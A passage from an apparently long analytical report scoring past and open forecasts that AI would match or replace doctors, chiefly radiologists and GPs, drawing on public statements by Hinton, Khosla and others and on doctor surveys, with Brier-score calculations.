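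The broad reading is closer to what most of these forecasters meant. Zworykin and Rakel wrote about family or primary care doctors, who see every kind of complaint, and Schwartz wrote about doctors' intellectual work in general. RAND's item is harder to classify, because interpreting symptoms could mean much less than making a diagnosis. An early version of the panel's list had a separate entry for automated diagnostics.

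The broad reading may be too strict for forecasts that computers would help doctors rather than replace them, since a program can be useful before it is as good as its user. It is also too lenient in one way, because the 2023 comparison used written cases and generalists. If the standard were to match the right specialist, every ratio in the last column would be higher.

The five ratios are also not independent evidence, because they all depend on when language models arrived. If that had happened ten years earlier, every ratio would have been lower, and Zworykin's forecast would have been almost exactly right. Zworykin's ratio is also low partly because he allowed 50 years, so his error of 11 years adds little to it. RAND's panel allowed 21 years and was wrong by 38 years.

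Sceptics made the opposite mistake. Brodman and colleagues were responding to what they said was a common claim, that diagnosis is largely intuitive and impossible to define. Anyone who concluded that a machine could therefore never diagnose patients as well as a doctor was wrong by 1972 for abdominal pain, and by 2023 for a wide range of written cases. The sceptics on RAND's panel claimed only that machines would not interpret symptoms within 20 years. On the broad reading they were right about the date, although neither of their reasons turned out to be a permanent barrier.

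## Public statements by AI researchers, investors and doctors since 2012

A second round of forecasts about doctors began around 2012, when deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, started winning contests in labelling photographs. RAND's panel had given dates in answer to set questions, but the new forecasters mostly spoke at conferences or in interviews. Later writers often shortened their statements or made them stronger, so some famous forecasts look worse in later accounts than they did originally.

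### What Hinton said in 2016

Hinton made the best-known forecast in 2016, at a conference that the podcast Data Skeptic identifies as Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence. He compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but hasn't looked down. He said people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would "do better than radiologists" within five years. The New Republic also quotes what he said next: "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already." He reasoned that a network can learn from far more scans than any person sees.

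Sources disagree about when Hinton gave this advice. Kawthalkar's *Should I have become a radiologist?* gives 24 November 2016, but Applied Radiology's *Rest assured, you are safe from artificial intelligence* quotes a tweet from October 2016 with the same advice. The talk probably took place in October, and the video may have appeared online in November. Hinton has since recalled a lecture at a hospital, so he may have given the advice more than once. The exact date makes little difference to the score, because the five-year period ended in late 2021 and the ten-year period by the end of November 2026.

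Many retellings leave out the ten years. Boys Who Cried AI, a website that collects failed predictions, ends the quotation at five years and gives 2021 as the predicted date. Fortune (2026) changed "might be 10 years" to ten "at most", which is firmer. Hinton himself has also changed the forecast. In Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), he recalled predicting that radiologists would no longer be reading scans in about five years. That is a forecast about whether AI would be used in their place, whereas in 2016 he had talked about whether it would do the job better.

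### Three verdicts on Hinton

Judged on single findings, Hinton's forecast came true within five years. By 2018 a network did at least as well as radiologists on 11 of 14 chest X-ray findings, which gives a wait ratio of 0.4 against the five-year date. If the test is whether AI did better than radiologists, the forecast could be scored on a 2021 study from Dhaka, in which five products outperformed radiologists at detecting tuberculosis. The ratio would then be 1. Judging the forecast on single findings is generous, because Hinton didn't limit it to a few findings.

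As a prediction about the whole specialty, the forecast was wrong at five years and at ten, though by less than most retellings suggest. In September 2026, a few weeks before the ten-year deadline, Alibaba's abdominal CT model beat 23 of 26 radiologists. 新智元's *Hinton错了！中国AI登顶Science，全球首个专家级通用影像AI来了* (2026) reports that the model also performed well outside the hospital that helped develop it. Its average AUC was about 0.895 at eight other centres and 0.904 on 27,267 emergency scans, compared with 0.913 in the main test.

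But abdominal CT is only one part of radiology, and the test left out much of what makes real cases difficult. The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Premature Autopsy* describes a radiologist who has to compare a CT scan of a pancreatic mass with an ultrasound from four months earlier or an MRI from two years earlier, and allow for the differences between the methods. On difficult images of all kinds, the best general-purpose models still scored below radiologists in July 2026. The wait ratio for radiology as a whole is therefore above 2 for the five-year date and above 1 for the ten-year date.

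The history of the Alibaba model helps explain the delay. The same team had earlier built separate models for cancers of the pancreas, stomach, bowel and oesophagus. Each took two or three years, because the team had to collect and label cases, then train and test the model. Zhang Jianpeng, one of the developers, wondered whether a lifetime would be long enough to cover every disease this way. The new model learned from existing reports instead, so it could use far more scans. Hinton was right that experience would matter, but developers could not use most of the available scans until they found a way to avoid labelling them by hand.

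The advice to stop training radiologists implied a forecast about jobs, because it made sense only if hospitals would need fewer radiologists by the time new trainees qualified. That forecast was wrong. In the US, the radiology part of the training takes four years, often followed by a year or two of further specialisation. Doctors who began it in 2017 finished from 2021 onwards and entered a profession with a shortage.

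Following the advice would also have caused a shortage of radiologists. If American hospitals had taken no radiology trainees from 2017, the first missing group would have been those due to finish in 2021. At roughly 1,000 posts a year, the country would have had about 6,000 fewer radiologists by the end of 2026, equal to a sixth of the number enrolled with Medicare in 2023. Hospitals would have felt most of that loss even if machines had overtaken radiologists at everything in the tenth year. The radiology trainee who wrote the New Republic article did know at least a few people who had chosen other careers because of such predictions.

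### How Hinton revised the forecast

According to *The New Republic*, Hinton predicted in 2023 that deep learning would match radiologists in another 10 or 15 years (between 2033 and 2038). In May 2025 he told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only image analysis. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. AuntMinnieEurope's *Hinton admits mistake in predicting AI will replace radiologists* reports his new forecast that "a combination of A.I. and a radiologist" would interpret most medical images.

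By June 2026 Hinton was calling the 2016 forecast "a bad prediction" and gave Big Technology two main reasons. The first was that demand for health care is elastic, so cheaper reading leads to more scans instead of fewer radiologists. The second was that he had misunderstood the job, because he had based his idea of a radiologist on a former student who interpreted scans all day and never talked to patients.

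The second reason is convincing, but there is still little evidence that AI has made reading much cheaper. The Alibaba model might provide some, since it cut radiologists' average reading time by 30.7% in its reader study, though nobody has shown the same saving in routine work. Ten years after his original forecast, Hinton still knew less about how the technology was used than about the technology itself. He put the number of approved systems for interpreting scans at around a hundred, when the FDA's list has more than a thousand radiology devices.

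He now expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, with radiologists consulted on a few very tricky cases. He said he didn't know whether there would be more or fewer radiologists than today. This forecast is more cautious about jobs than his 2016 advice, but he gave no date for it. Almost any premature forecaster can also claim to have been "wrong on timing but not direction" for as long as the event remains possible.

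### Vinod Khosla

Vinod Khosla, a technology investor and co-founder of Sun Microsystems, made one of the earliest forecasts of this period and one of the best. In January 2012, he wrote in *Do we Need Doctors or Algorithms?* that he expected to be able to ask his phone, within 10 to 15 years, for a medical opinion "far more accurate" than the average physician's. His forecast depended on continued investment and on the American Medical Association not blocking the technology politically. He thought patients would still need the top 10 or 20% of doctors for at least two decades.

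Most people know a different version of Khosla's forecast. Liu (2012), a primary care doctor who heard Khosla speak that August, reported that he said machines could replace 80% of doctors. In an interview with MIT Technology Review (2014), the claim was that machines could replace 80% of what doctors do, which is about tasks rather than people. The website Boys Who Cried AI adds a deadline of "within the next decade" and cites the 2012 article, which contains no such sentence. It marks the forecast wrong because the number of doctors grew, but that can't show whether machines could do 80% of doctors' tasks.

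Khosla's actual forecast did well. In November 2023, a Google model beat unaided doctors by a wide margin on written cases, which gives a wait ratio of 1.2 if the forecast is taken as ten years and 0.8 if it is taken as fifteen. On a stricter reading, the machine has to be far more accurate than doctors with patients' everyday complaints. The small trial of AMIE in early 2026 found it only about as good as the clinic's doctors, though the forecast has until January 2027 to come true on this reading. Khosla was less accurate about the intermediate steps. He suggested, with question marks, that software would offer second opinions in three or seven years. If those had to be as good as a middling doctor's, they took about 12 years.

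His later forecasts about radiologists were bolder and less accurate. In Xconomy's *Vinod Khosla on A.I., Health, and the Future of Working (or Not)* (October 2017), he said that Zebra Medical Vision, an Israeli company in which his firm was an early investor, would read images better and much faster than a radiologist, for a dollar each. The same year, according to AuntMinnie's *Venture capitalist* (2019), he said on a podcast that AI would make radiologists obsolete within five years. This forecast was wrong, and hospitals had a shortage of radiologists in 2022.

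In 2019 Khosla said that any radiologist still practising in ten years would be "killing patients every day". DP Tribune's *Why Vinod Khosla thinks radiologists still practicing in 10 years* reports that the ten years allowed time for the public to accept the technology, and that he gave oncologists about 15 years. He also said that general practitioners would become more valuable, although in 2012 he had expected machines to take over ordinary doctor's visits first. The evidence so far supports his 2012 order, since AI's lead over generalists on written cases is larger than its lead over radiologists on most images.

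### Emanuel, Obermeyer and Ng

Ezekiel Emanuel, a doctor who helped design the US health reforms of 2010, reportedly made the shortest-term forecast about radiologists. Carestream, which sells imaging equipment, wrote that he suggested in a spring 2016 speech to the American College of Radiology that computers might replace radiologists in four to five years. Siegel and Erickson's slides for a debate between two radiologists, *Its Elementary Watson. Will Computers Replace Radiologists in 20 years?*, give nearly the same account. Both sources also include the same story about a company head who called radiologists "wasted protoplasm", so they probably count as one source. If the account is accurate, the forecast had failed by 2021, though Emanuel said only that computers might replace radiologists.

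Emanuel's published forecasts that year were milder. AuntMinnie's *Will machine learning turn radiologists into losers?* (2016) describes two articles from September. In one, Emanuel and a co-author expected machine learning to become a "powerful force" in radiology within five to ten years. That came true on a lenient reading, since about half of radiologists used some AI by 2024. In the other, Ziad Obermeyer and Emanuel wrote that machine learning would "displace much of the work of radiologists and anatomical pathologists" over years rather than decades. It hadn't done so by December 2026, but "years" could mean five or fifteen, so the forecast is too vague to call wrong.

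Obermeyer and Emanuel also wrote that algorithms could already replace the second radiologist who reads a mammogram. The first trial to support this came out seven years later, in 2023. Emanuel later told an interviewer that radiologists were "definitely out of a job in the next decade", according to Chief Healthcare Executive's *Evolution, Not Extinction*. That decade ends in the late 2020s.

Andrew Ng, an AI researcher at Stanford University, made weaker predictions about radiologists than many people remember. *Applied Radiology*, citing *The Economist*, quotes him as saying that a specialised radiologist "may now be in greater danger" of being replaced by a machine than the radiologist's own assistant. This remark compares two risks and gives no date. In November 2017, when his group released CheXNet, Ng asked on Twitter whether radiologists should worry about their jobs and said the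 network diagnosed pneumonia better than they did. The question wasn't a forecast, and the claim about pneumonia is still disputed.

### The doctors' debate

On 30 November 2016, at the annual meeting of the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), the radiologists Bradley Erickson and Eliot Siegel debated whether machines would replace their profession. RSNA's *Not So Elementary* (2016) reports the debate, which is unusually useful because both sides gave dates. Erickson, of the Mayo Clinic, thought deep learning would probably be able to write reports for mammograms and chest X-rays in five years and for most other imaging in 15 to 20. Siegel, of the University of Maryland, thought it "silly" to expect replacement in 20 years or in their lifetimes, and predicted that there would be more radiologists in 20 years.

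Erickson and Siegel disagreed mainly about whether AI's success with ordinary photographs would carry over to medical scans. Erickson thought it would, because computing power, money and data were all growing quickly. Siegel replied that naming what is in an image is much easier than spotting an abnormality in it, and that a faster computer would only reach the wrong diagnosis sooner. He also expected trouble with regulators and asked whom a patient would sue after a mistake.

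Siegel was wrong about the science, at least for narrow tasks. Within two years, the same kind of network that labelled photographs matched radiologists on most of a list of chest X-ray findings. *What are the limits of AI in radiology?* (Chamoff, 2018) describes a 2018 talk in which Siegel used a children's puzzle with a snowman on a sunny day and said that no computer could beat a five-year-old at spotting what was wrong. In March 2023, OpenAI showed GPT-4 explaining what was odd about a photograph of a man ironing clothes on a moving taxi. This suggests that such reasoning was closer than Siegel thought, although one example doesn't show that the model could beat a child. The ability did not come with expert skill in radiology, so the puzzle was also a poor guide to when machines would read scans well.

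Siegel had already made one testable claim in 2014, when he offered to wash the car of the first developer whose program found the adrenal glands, two small organs above the kidneys, more consistently than an eight-year-old with 15 minutes' training. By about 2018 Erickson's group had a program that found them more than 98% of the time if it was given the outline of the kidney. That program probably met Siegel's challenge, although nobody seems to have tested an eight-year-old for comparison.

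Erickson's mistakes were about how widely AI would be used. In August 2016 he said that computers could be reading most routine mammograms and chest X-rays within ten years (Mitchell, 2016, *Will computers replace radiologists?*). In August 2026, radiologists still read nearly all of them. Around 2018 he predicted that software would routinely outline and measure every major organ on common scans within five years. About half of radiologists still used no AI in 2024, so such measurement can't have been routine.

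Erickson also treated weak evidence as strong. In the debate slides he cited DeepRadiologyNet, a system for reading CT scans of the head, as evidence that computers could already write high-quality reports. Its rate of important misses was 0.0367%, against an estimated 0.82% for radiologists. However, the two rates weren't comparable, because the system's rate covered only the scans for which its confidence was highest.

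### Forecasts that radiologists would adapt

Many other experts took a middle position, but they rarely made it specific enough to be proved wrong. Saurabh Jha and Eric Topol argued in *JAMA* in December 2016 that radiologists and pathologists should become "information specialists" who manage what AI extracts from images. This was mainly advice, and it had no deadline. In RSNA's *Evolution of Machine Learning Will Strengthen Radiology* (2016), Keith Dreyer of Massachusetts General Hospital said that AI would augment radiologists rather than make them obsolete. *Machine learning*, a 2018 review article, made a forecast that almost any outcome would fit. It predicted that the job would be "very different" in 5, 10 and 20 years, but added that the job had also changed over the previous 20.

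Professional bodies' forecasts were no more precise. In 2022 the European Society of Radiology's *Attracting the next generation of radiologists* called it a misconception that AI would replace radiologists "in a foreseeable future". The statement was meant to attract students to radiology, and it gave no date by which anyone could check it.

Curtis Langlotz, the Stanford radiologist, is known for saying that AI won't replace radiologists but "radiologists who use AI will replace those who don't". The second half is a forecast of job losses, though people usually quote the statement as reassurance. There is no sign of those losses yet, and with radiologists in short supply, those who avoid AI can't have had much trouble finding work. Langlotz gave no date, so the forecast could still come true.

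*Prediction Machines*, a 2018 book on the economics of AI by Gans and his co-authors, was more specific about the work. It listed five roles that people would keep in the short and medium term: choosing the image, using live images during procedures, interpreting the machine's output, training machines on new technologies and overruling them when necessary. People still do all five. But the book left open whether radiologists, other specialists or a new profession would do them, so it didn't predict that radiologists would keep their jobs.

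Maciej Mazurowski, who works on AI for medical imaging, thought colleagues had become too reassuring. In a 2019 article he argued that AI might seriously disrupt the radiology workforce, even if software couldn't do everything a radiologist does. If it halved the time needed for each scan and demand for scans less than doubled, hospitals would need fewer radiologists. The disruption hasn't happened so far, but seven years without it don't disprove a warning that it "may" happen.

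In October 2025 Kawthalkar, a radiologist working in England, wrote that AI was nowhere near replacing radiologists and might not be able to for decades. He cited the poor results of general-purpose models on *Radiology's Last Exam* and said that a few years wouldn't solve the problem because it lay in how the models work. Within two months a new model had done much better, and by July 2026 one model had come close to radiologists' accuracy on the second version of the test. His forecast about jobs may still prove right, but his explanation of why the models performed badly already looks doubtful.

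### The register

The table lists the statements that are specific enough to score, or nearly so. "Right" and "wrong" refer to the position in December 2026.

| Who and when | Claim | Outcome meant | Deadline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khosla, January 2012 | Software gives far better opinions than the average doctor | Test parity | 2022–2027 | Right on written cases, not shown with patients |
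| Siegel, April 2014 | An eight-year-old finds adrenal glands more consistently than any program | Test parity | None | Probably refuted by 2018 |
| Emanuel, spring 2016, second-hand | Computers might replace radiologists | Job replacement | 2020–2021 | Wrong |
| Erickson, August 2016 | Computers could read most routine mammograms and chest X-rays | Autonomous use | 2026 | Wrong |
| Obermeyer and Emanuel, September 2016 | Machines displace much of radiologists' and pathologists' work | Use and jobs | "Years" | Too vague, not true so far |
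| Hinton, October 2016 | Deep learning does better than radiologists | Test parity | 2021, perhaps 2026 | Right for some findings, wrong for the specialty |
| Hinton, October 2016 | No need to train more radiologists | Job replacement, implied | By the time trainees qualify | Wrong |
| Siegel, November 2016 | More radiologists than today | Jobs | 2036 | Open, on course |
| Khosla, 2017 | Radiologists are obsolete | Job replacement | 2022 | Wrong |
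| Siegel, about 2018 | "Zero chance" that computers replace radiologists as first readers | Autonomous use | About 2038 | Open |
| Khosla, 2019 | Radiologists who still practise cause deaths | Beyond trial parity | 2029 | Open |

All the confident forecasts about the use of medical AI and its effect on jobs whose dates have passed were too early. Forecasts about what machines could do have a mixed record. Khosla's first one was about right, while Hinton's was right about single findings but is harder to judge overall because the verdict depends on how much of radiology it covers. The sceptics did better on jobs than on capability, and Siegel was right about employment.

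We can't tell from the register whether these people were well calibrated. Only Siegel gave anything like a probability, and his "zero chance" will get a Brier score of either 0, the best possible, or 1, the worst. A scorer would have to convert the others' words into probabilities. Hinton's score depends almost entirely on what the scorer thinks he was forecasting. If "completely obvious" is read as 95% by 2021, he scores 0.0025 for single findings and 0.90 for the whole specialty.

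The failed forecasts also aren't independent. Emanuel, Hinton and Khosla all expected much the same event within about five years, so their errors count as little more than one. Some forecasters had an interest in the outcome. Khosla had invested in a company that sold imaging software, and Siegel and Langlotz belonged to the profession under threat. These forecasts are a biased sample, like the famous ones of the 1970s.

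### Forecasts still open

Several prominent people made new forecasts in 2025 and 2026.

| Forecast | Deadline | What would decide it |
|---|---|---|
| Bill Gates, February 2025: great medical advice becomes free and commonplace | About 2035 | Trials showing that free services match doctors, and surveys showing that most people can use them |
| John Halamka, May 2025: not using AI will be malpractice | 2030 | Courts or professional bodies treating failure to use AI as negligence |
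| Elon Musk, January 2026: robots are better than the best surgeons, and outnumber human surgeons | January 2029 | Trials on patients, and a count of the robots able to operate at that level |
| Hinton, June 2026: AI reads nearly all scans | None | The share of scans that no radiologist reads |

Halamka, an executive at the Mayo Clinic, expects people and AI to work together, so his forecast could come true without any job losses. Hinton gave no date for his forecast, so it could be proven right but never proven wrong.

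Elon Musk's forecast is the boldest and the easiest to check. He made it in a podcast interview, which eWeek's *Elon Musk Predicts Robots Will Be Better Surgeons Than Humans* (2026) dates to 6 January. The host asked when Optimus, the humanoid robot Tesla is developing, would be a better surgeon than the best humans. Musk answered three years, and Newswav reports that he meant "three years at scale". The best published result for an autonomous robot is still one stage of gallbladder removal on organs from dead pigs. Two weeks after the interview, Musk said he expected production of Optimus to start very slowly (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Elon Musk predicts ‘agonizingly slow’ Cybercab and Optimus rollout*, 2026).

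Arthur Caplan, a bioethicist at New York University, told The Independent that widespread use of robots for major surgery would be "impossible for many, many years". Caplan will have been right about Musk's date if robots aren't widely used for major surgery by January 2029, but "many, many years" sets no later date for checking his own forecast.

Like Hinton, Musk went from forecasting what machines would do to giving advice about training. When asked, he agreed that people shouldn't go to medical school and said it would become "an expensive hobby" at some point, according to Financial News (2026). An American who entered medical school in 2026 would normally finish training as a surgeon around 2035. Whether that person should have gone depends on how many surgeons hospitals need then, which doesn't follow from Musk's forecast for 2029 even if it comes true.

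## Surveys that asked doctors what machines would be able to do

Most of the people in the register had chosen to speak in public, often because they had strong views. Surveys also reach doctors who would never have made a public prediction, and they ask everyone the same question. The most useful survey for scoring asked British general practitioners (GPs, or family doctors) whether and when machines would be able to take over each part of their work.

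### Six tasks and a ten-year window

For *Computerization and the future of primary care*, Blease, Bernstein and colleagues (2018) recruited GPs in June 2018 through Doctors.net.uk, an online network for British doctors. Of the 1,474 GPs they invited, 720 (49%) replied. For each of six tasks, the GPs rated how likely it was that future technology would be able to "fully replace and not merely aid" doctors, and do the task at least as well as the average GP. The four options ran from "extremely unlikely" to "extremely likely", with no "don't know". Those who thought replacement likely then chose how soon they expected it, from 0–4 years to more than 50.

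Most GPs thought it unlikely that technology would ever fully replace them at diagnosis (68%) or empathic care (94%). They split almost evenly on prognosis, or predicting the course of an illness. Documentation, such as updating medical records, was the only task that a large majority (80%) expected technology to take over.

The share of all GPs who expected a capability within ten years is the share who thought it likely at all, multiplied by the share of those who expected it within ten years. For diagnosis, 32% thought replacement likely and 35% of those expected it within ten years, which gives 11% of all GPs. *Understanding, experience and attitudes towards artificial intelligence technologies for clinical decision support*, a 2024 paper on hearing care, reports that 79% of GPs expected software to automate documentation within ten years, but that was the share among GPs who thought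 it likely at all. The share of all GPs was 64%.

| Task | Thought replacement likely | Of those, within ten years | Share of all GPs | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | 80% | 79% | 64% | 0.13 | 0.40 |
| Prognosis | 53% | 49% | 26% | 0.55 | 0.07 |
| Referral to other professionals | 38% | 58% | 22% | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Personal treatment plans | 39% | 57% | 22% | 0.61 | 0.05 |
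| Diagnosis | 32% | 35% | 11% | 0.79 | 0.01 |
| Empathic care | 6% | 28% | 1.5% | 0.97 | Below 0.001 |

The score for diagnosis, for example, is (0.114 − 1)² = 0.79 if machines can do it by the deadline and (0.114 − 0)² = 0.01 if they can't. Across the six tasks, the GPs would average 0.61 if machines could do all six by then, 0.10 if they could do none, and 0.05 if they could do only the documentation. Answering 50% for every task would score 0.25.

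These scores rest on the assumption that the share of GPs who expected an event equals the probability the group gave it. No GP stated a probability. If every GP had put the chance at 40%, they would all have answered "unlikely" and the share would have been zero. The shares may also make the group look more certain than it was. If the GPs who expected a capability within ten years gave it a 70% chance on average, and the rest gave it 15%, the group's average would be 21% for diagnosis instead of 11%, and 50% for documentation instead of 64%. The score for diagnosis, should that capability arrive within the ten years, would improve from 0.79 to 0.62.

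The scores are provisional because the ten years end in June 2028. The result will also depend on how strictly the scorer reads "fully replace". Blease and colleagues asked what technology would be able to do, so the GPs' forecasts aren't wrong just because clinics still employ doctors, but a system that needs a doctor to check its work has not fully replaced one.

In November 2023, less than five and a half years after the survey, a Google model beat unaided doctors at diagnosing difficult written cases. The survey described the task as "analyze patient information to reach diagnoses", which could mean only reasoning from facts already collected. On that reading, the event has happened and the GPs score 0.79. Blease and colleagues acknowledged that critics might find the description too vague because it doesn't mention getting information from the patient. If the machine must do that too,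 with real patients and no doctor standing by, the event had not happened by December 2026. The best candidate is the small trial of AMIE, in which a doctor monitored every chat. If nothing better appears by June 2028, the GPs will score 0.01.

A scorer who reads the question strictly for diagnosis should also read it strictly for documentation, where a strict reading counts against the GPs. Documentation was the only task that most of them expected machines to take over within ten years. Software now drafts notes and letters, but doctors still have to correct them, so machines haven't fully taken over the task. The ten-year period has 18 months left.

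The GPs were also poor at judging which abilities would come first. They gave documentation about 40 times the chance they gave empathic care. Yet the first credible test results for empathetic written replies, clinical summaries and diagnosis from written cases all came between April and November 2023, and those for empathetic replies came first. The GPs had good reasons to see these as very different kinds of work, but one kind of language model could do all three. The six forecasts therefore aren't independent tests of the GPs' judgement.

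### Psychiatrists and medical students

Doraiswamy, Blease and Bodner (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Psychiatry*, asked 791 psychiatrists in 22 countries almost the same question, but about ten tasks. They recruited through Sermo, another online network for doctors, and did not report a response rate. Of the psychiatrists, 83% thought it unlikely that technology would ever replace them in providing empathic care. Two-thirds thought the same about the mental status examination, in which a psychiatrist assesses a patient's mood, thinking and behaviour. Three-quarters expected technology to be able to take over documentation.

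The two surveys can't show whether the psychiatrists or the GPs were more sceptical about diagnosis, because they offered different answer options. Replacement was rated likely by 54% of the psychiatrists, compared with 32% of the GPs, but the 54% includes psychiatrists who answered "somewhat likely", an option the GPs didn't have. Only 26% of the psychiatrists chose "likely" or "extremely likely". If they had been given the GPs' four options, their figure would probably have fallen between 26% and 54%, a range that includes the GPs' 32%.

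The psychiatrists' published timescales for diagnosis cover only those who thought it "likely" or "extremely likely" that machines would gain this ability. Of these, 73% expected it within ten years, which is about 19% of the whole sample, not counting anyone who answered "somewhat likely". The ten years end in mid-2029, so this forecast can't be judged yet either.

Younger people did not expect faster progress. In *Computerization of the Work of General Practitioners*, Blease, Kharko and colleagues (2023) gave the GPs' six questions to final-year medical students at three Irish medical schools in 2019 and 2020. Of 585 students, 252 replied. About 8% of those who answered expected machines to be able to replace GPs at diagnosis within ten years, 56% at documentation and 1% at empathic care. All three figures are slightly lower than those for the GPs. Among the GPs who thought machines would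 eventually take over diagnosis, older GPs tended to expect it sooner.

### What doctors expected for jobs

Radiologists are the doctors usually predicted to be replaced by AI, but very few of them expected full replacement. *An international survey on AI in radiology in 1041 radiologists* (Huisman, Ranschaert and colleagues, 2021) asked radiologists and trainees from 54 countries in 2019 what roles AI would have in the longer term. Respondents could choose several answers, and 47% chose partial replacement of radiologists. The paper's text reports that 31 people (3%) chose full replacement, but its table reports 11 (1%).

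Radiologists were less calm in the other half of the same survey, where Huisman and colleagues asked whether AI threatened their jobs. Thirteen percent thought AI put the diagnostic radiologist's job in danger, and another 25% thought it might. Most of these worried respondents expected their role to change, not disappear. The response rate was only 2.6% among members of the Italian radiology society, 2.2% in France and 13.7% in the Netherlands. People with an interest in AI were probably more likely to reply, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to the views of the whole profession.

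*A survey of clinicians on the use of artificial intelligence* (Scheetz, Rothschild and colleagues, 2021) covered 632 specialists and trainees in Australia and New Zealand in mid-2019. The response rates were 20.4% for ophthalmologists, 13.2% for dermatologists, and 5.1% for radiologists and radiation oncologists. According to the results section, 71% expected AI to affect the need for staff at least somewhat within ten years, and 86% expected this after that. The abstract wrongly gives 86% as the figure for the next decade.

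Even the correct figure can't be scored as a forecast of job losses, because AI could affect the need for staff by increasing it. The survey also found that 60% expected AI to have a "noticeable impact" on their specialty within five years, which is also too vague to score. By mid-2024 about half of radiologists used some AI, but people could disagree about whether that is a noticeable impact.

*Diagnostic radiology and its future* (Kwee, Almaghrabi and Kwee, 2023) reports a late 2022 survey of doctors who had published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* or *The Lancet*. There were 331 respondents who were not radiologists, most of whom worked in academic hospitals. Asked whether AI would make diagnostic radiologists redundant within ten years, 60% said no, 16% said yes and 23% were undecided. Nearly half expected hospitals to need more radiologists, and 14% expected them to need fewer.

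This forecast has a date, late 2032, and a fairly clear event. Treating the 16% who said yes as the group's probability gives a Brier score of 0.03 if radiologists are still needed then. Counting each undecided doctor as half a yes raises the probability to 28% and the score to 0.08. Both would be good scores, but if AI has made radiologists redundant by then, the score will be at least 0.5 with either method.

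Other doctors were more pessimistic about jobs in their own profession. In a nationwide survey of 3,666 trainees, reported in *Radiology Residents’ Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), 30% agreed that AI would reduce the demand for radiologists. For *Physician perceptions of artificial intelligence in Northern Italy healthcare*, Torricelli, Torricelli and colleagues (2025) received replies from 176 of 362 doctors, about half of them radiologists. When asked to pick the main consequences of AI for medical employment, 71% included fewer jobs for doctors. About a third thought that some specialties could disappear, and most of those named radiology. Neither result included a date by which these changes would happen.

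### The panel of informaticians

Health informaticians study how medicine uses data and computers, so they might be expected to know more than GPs about what was coming. *US Primary Care in 2029* (Blease, Kharko and colleagues, 2020) collected their forecasts using the Delphi method, which RAND had also used in 1964. The study ran from September 2019 to January 2020 and invited 29 informaticians, of whom 16 answered the first round and 13 completed the other two. The panel wrote its own predictions in the first round and then rated them on seven-point scales, where 4 meant no change or uncertainty.

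The panel expected AI to help doctors by 2029 more than it expected AI to do their work. It thought that diagnostic accuracy would increase (an average rating of 5.5), that doctors would routinely use AI for their most difficult cases (5.6), and that patients would routinely use AI to diagnose themselves (5.4). The forecast about patients already looks good, since many now ask chatbots about their health. The panel tended to doubt that AI would directly provide empathic care (3.3), but its members did not agree closely enough for the researchers to call this a consensus.

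The informaticians were far more cautious than the GPs about documentation. They rated the likely change in doctors' documentation burden at 3.6, just below the rating for no change. The evidence so far falls between the two forecasts, because AI note-taking has saved doctors only a little time.

The panel also rejected a statement that there was a 90% chance that primary care doctors would be obsolete in 100 years. This doesn't show that the panel thought obsolescence was unlikely, because someone who put the chance at 70% should also have rejected the statement. The 50-year version had the same flaw, and the panel rejected it about as firmly, with average ratings of 2.5 and 2.8. These answers can't be converted into probabilities or scored against a date.

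One change between rounds suggests that feedback can make a panel's forecast worse. In the second round, seven of the 13 members thought AI would need technological breakthroughs to diagnose more accurately. Of the breakthroughs listed, they agreed most strongly that human-level language processing was needed. After members had seen the group's answers, only three still thought any breakthrough was necessary. The seven had been right about diagnosis from written cases, because the progress in 2023 came from language models.

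### How views have moved since chatbots

Doctors have started using AI much faster than they have changed their minds about what it can replace. Kharko, Locher and colleagues surveyed 1,006 British GPs in February 2024 for *Generative artificial intelligence in medicine* (2025) and found that 20% had used chatbots such as ChatGPT in their clinical work. Most (59%) agreed at least somewhat that such tools would improve documentation. Two-thirds disagreed that they would improve empathy, although a chatbot had outscored doctors on written empathy ten months earlier.

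By January 2026, 52% of GPs in a later survey used generative AI at work. *Generative artificial intelligence adoption and the future of the primary care profession* (Blease, Garcia Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,004 replies, collected through the same network as in 2018. The survey has no conventional response rate, because the network shows its monthly survey to whoever logs in and closes it at about 1,000 replies. Of the GPs who replied, 16% expected AI to replace some core skills within ten years, while 41% expected those skills to stay largely unchanged. Over 20 years, 59% expected AI to reshape the job but GPs to remain central, 11% expected AI to do most of the work under doctors' supervision, and 3% expected it to largely replace GPs.

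The new question was about what would happen, not what technology would be able to do, and many GPs may not think of documentation as a core skill. The 16% therefore doesn't show that GPs had become more sceptical since 2018. The GPs' use of AI in the new survey does fit the 2018 ranking of tasks. Among those who used it, 51% used it to write letters and 41% to take notes during consultations, but only 28% to suggest possible diagnoses. This suggests the GPs surveyed in 2018 were better at predicting which tasks doctors would hand over first than which tasks machines would do well in tests.

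*Artificial Intelligence in Mental Health Care* (Alsalman, 2026) allows a fairer comparison over time because it reused the psychiatrists' ten tasks in a survey in Saudi Arabia in late 2025. The share of respondents who thought AI could fully replace doctors at documentation was 79%, compared with 75% in 2019. The share rose from 17% to 24% for empathic care and fell from 48% to no more than 30% for detecting suicidal thoughts. The survey had only 100 respondents, well short of its target of 384, and two-thirds of them were family doctors. Still, the results show no sign of the large shift one might expect after six years in which language models went from a research topic to an everyday tool.

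### Self-interest or knowledge of the work

Doctors seem to have underestimated what machines would be able to do, at least in tests. Most GPs thought that machines would never match them at diagnosis, and many of the rest expected it to take more than ten years, but machines matched GPs on written cases in less than six. Doctors' forecasts about jobs have been more accurate so far, since no country has replaced its GPs, psychiatrists or radiologists. That result is provisional, because the surveys' job forecasts that give a date run to 2032 or later. These forecasts were also easier to get right, because so far they have only required that nothing dramatic happen.

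Not wanting to be replaced might lead doctors to say that machines can't replace them. The Irish students' answers provide some evidence for this. Compared with students who planned to become GPs, those who planned to enter other specialties thought technology more likely to replace GPs at deciding on referrals, and expected AI to have more effect on GPs' work over the next 25 years. Blease and colleagues warn of "self-preserving optimism biases" among students. However, the difference could also arise if believing that AI would transform general practice led some students to avoid it.

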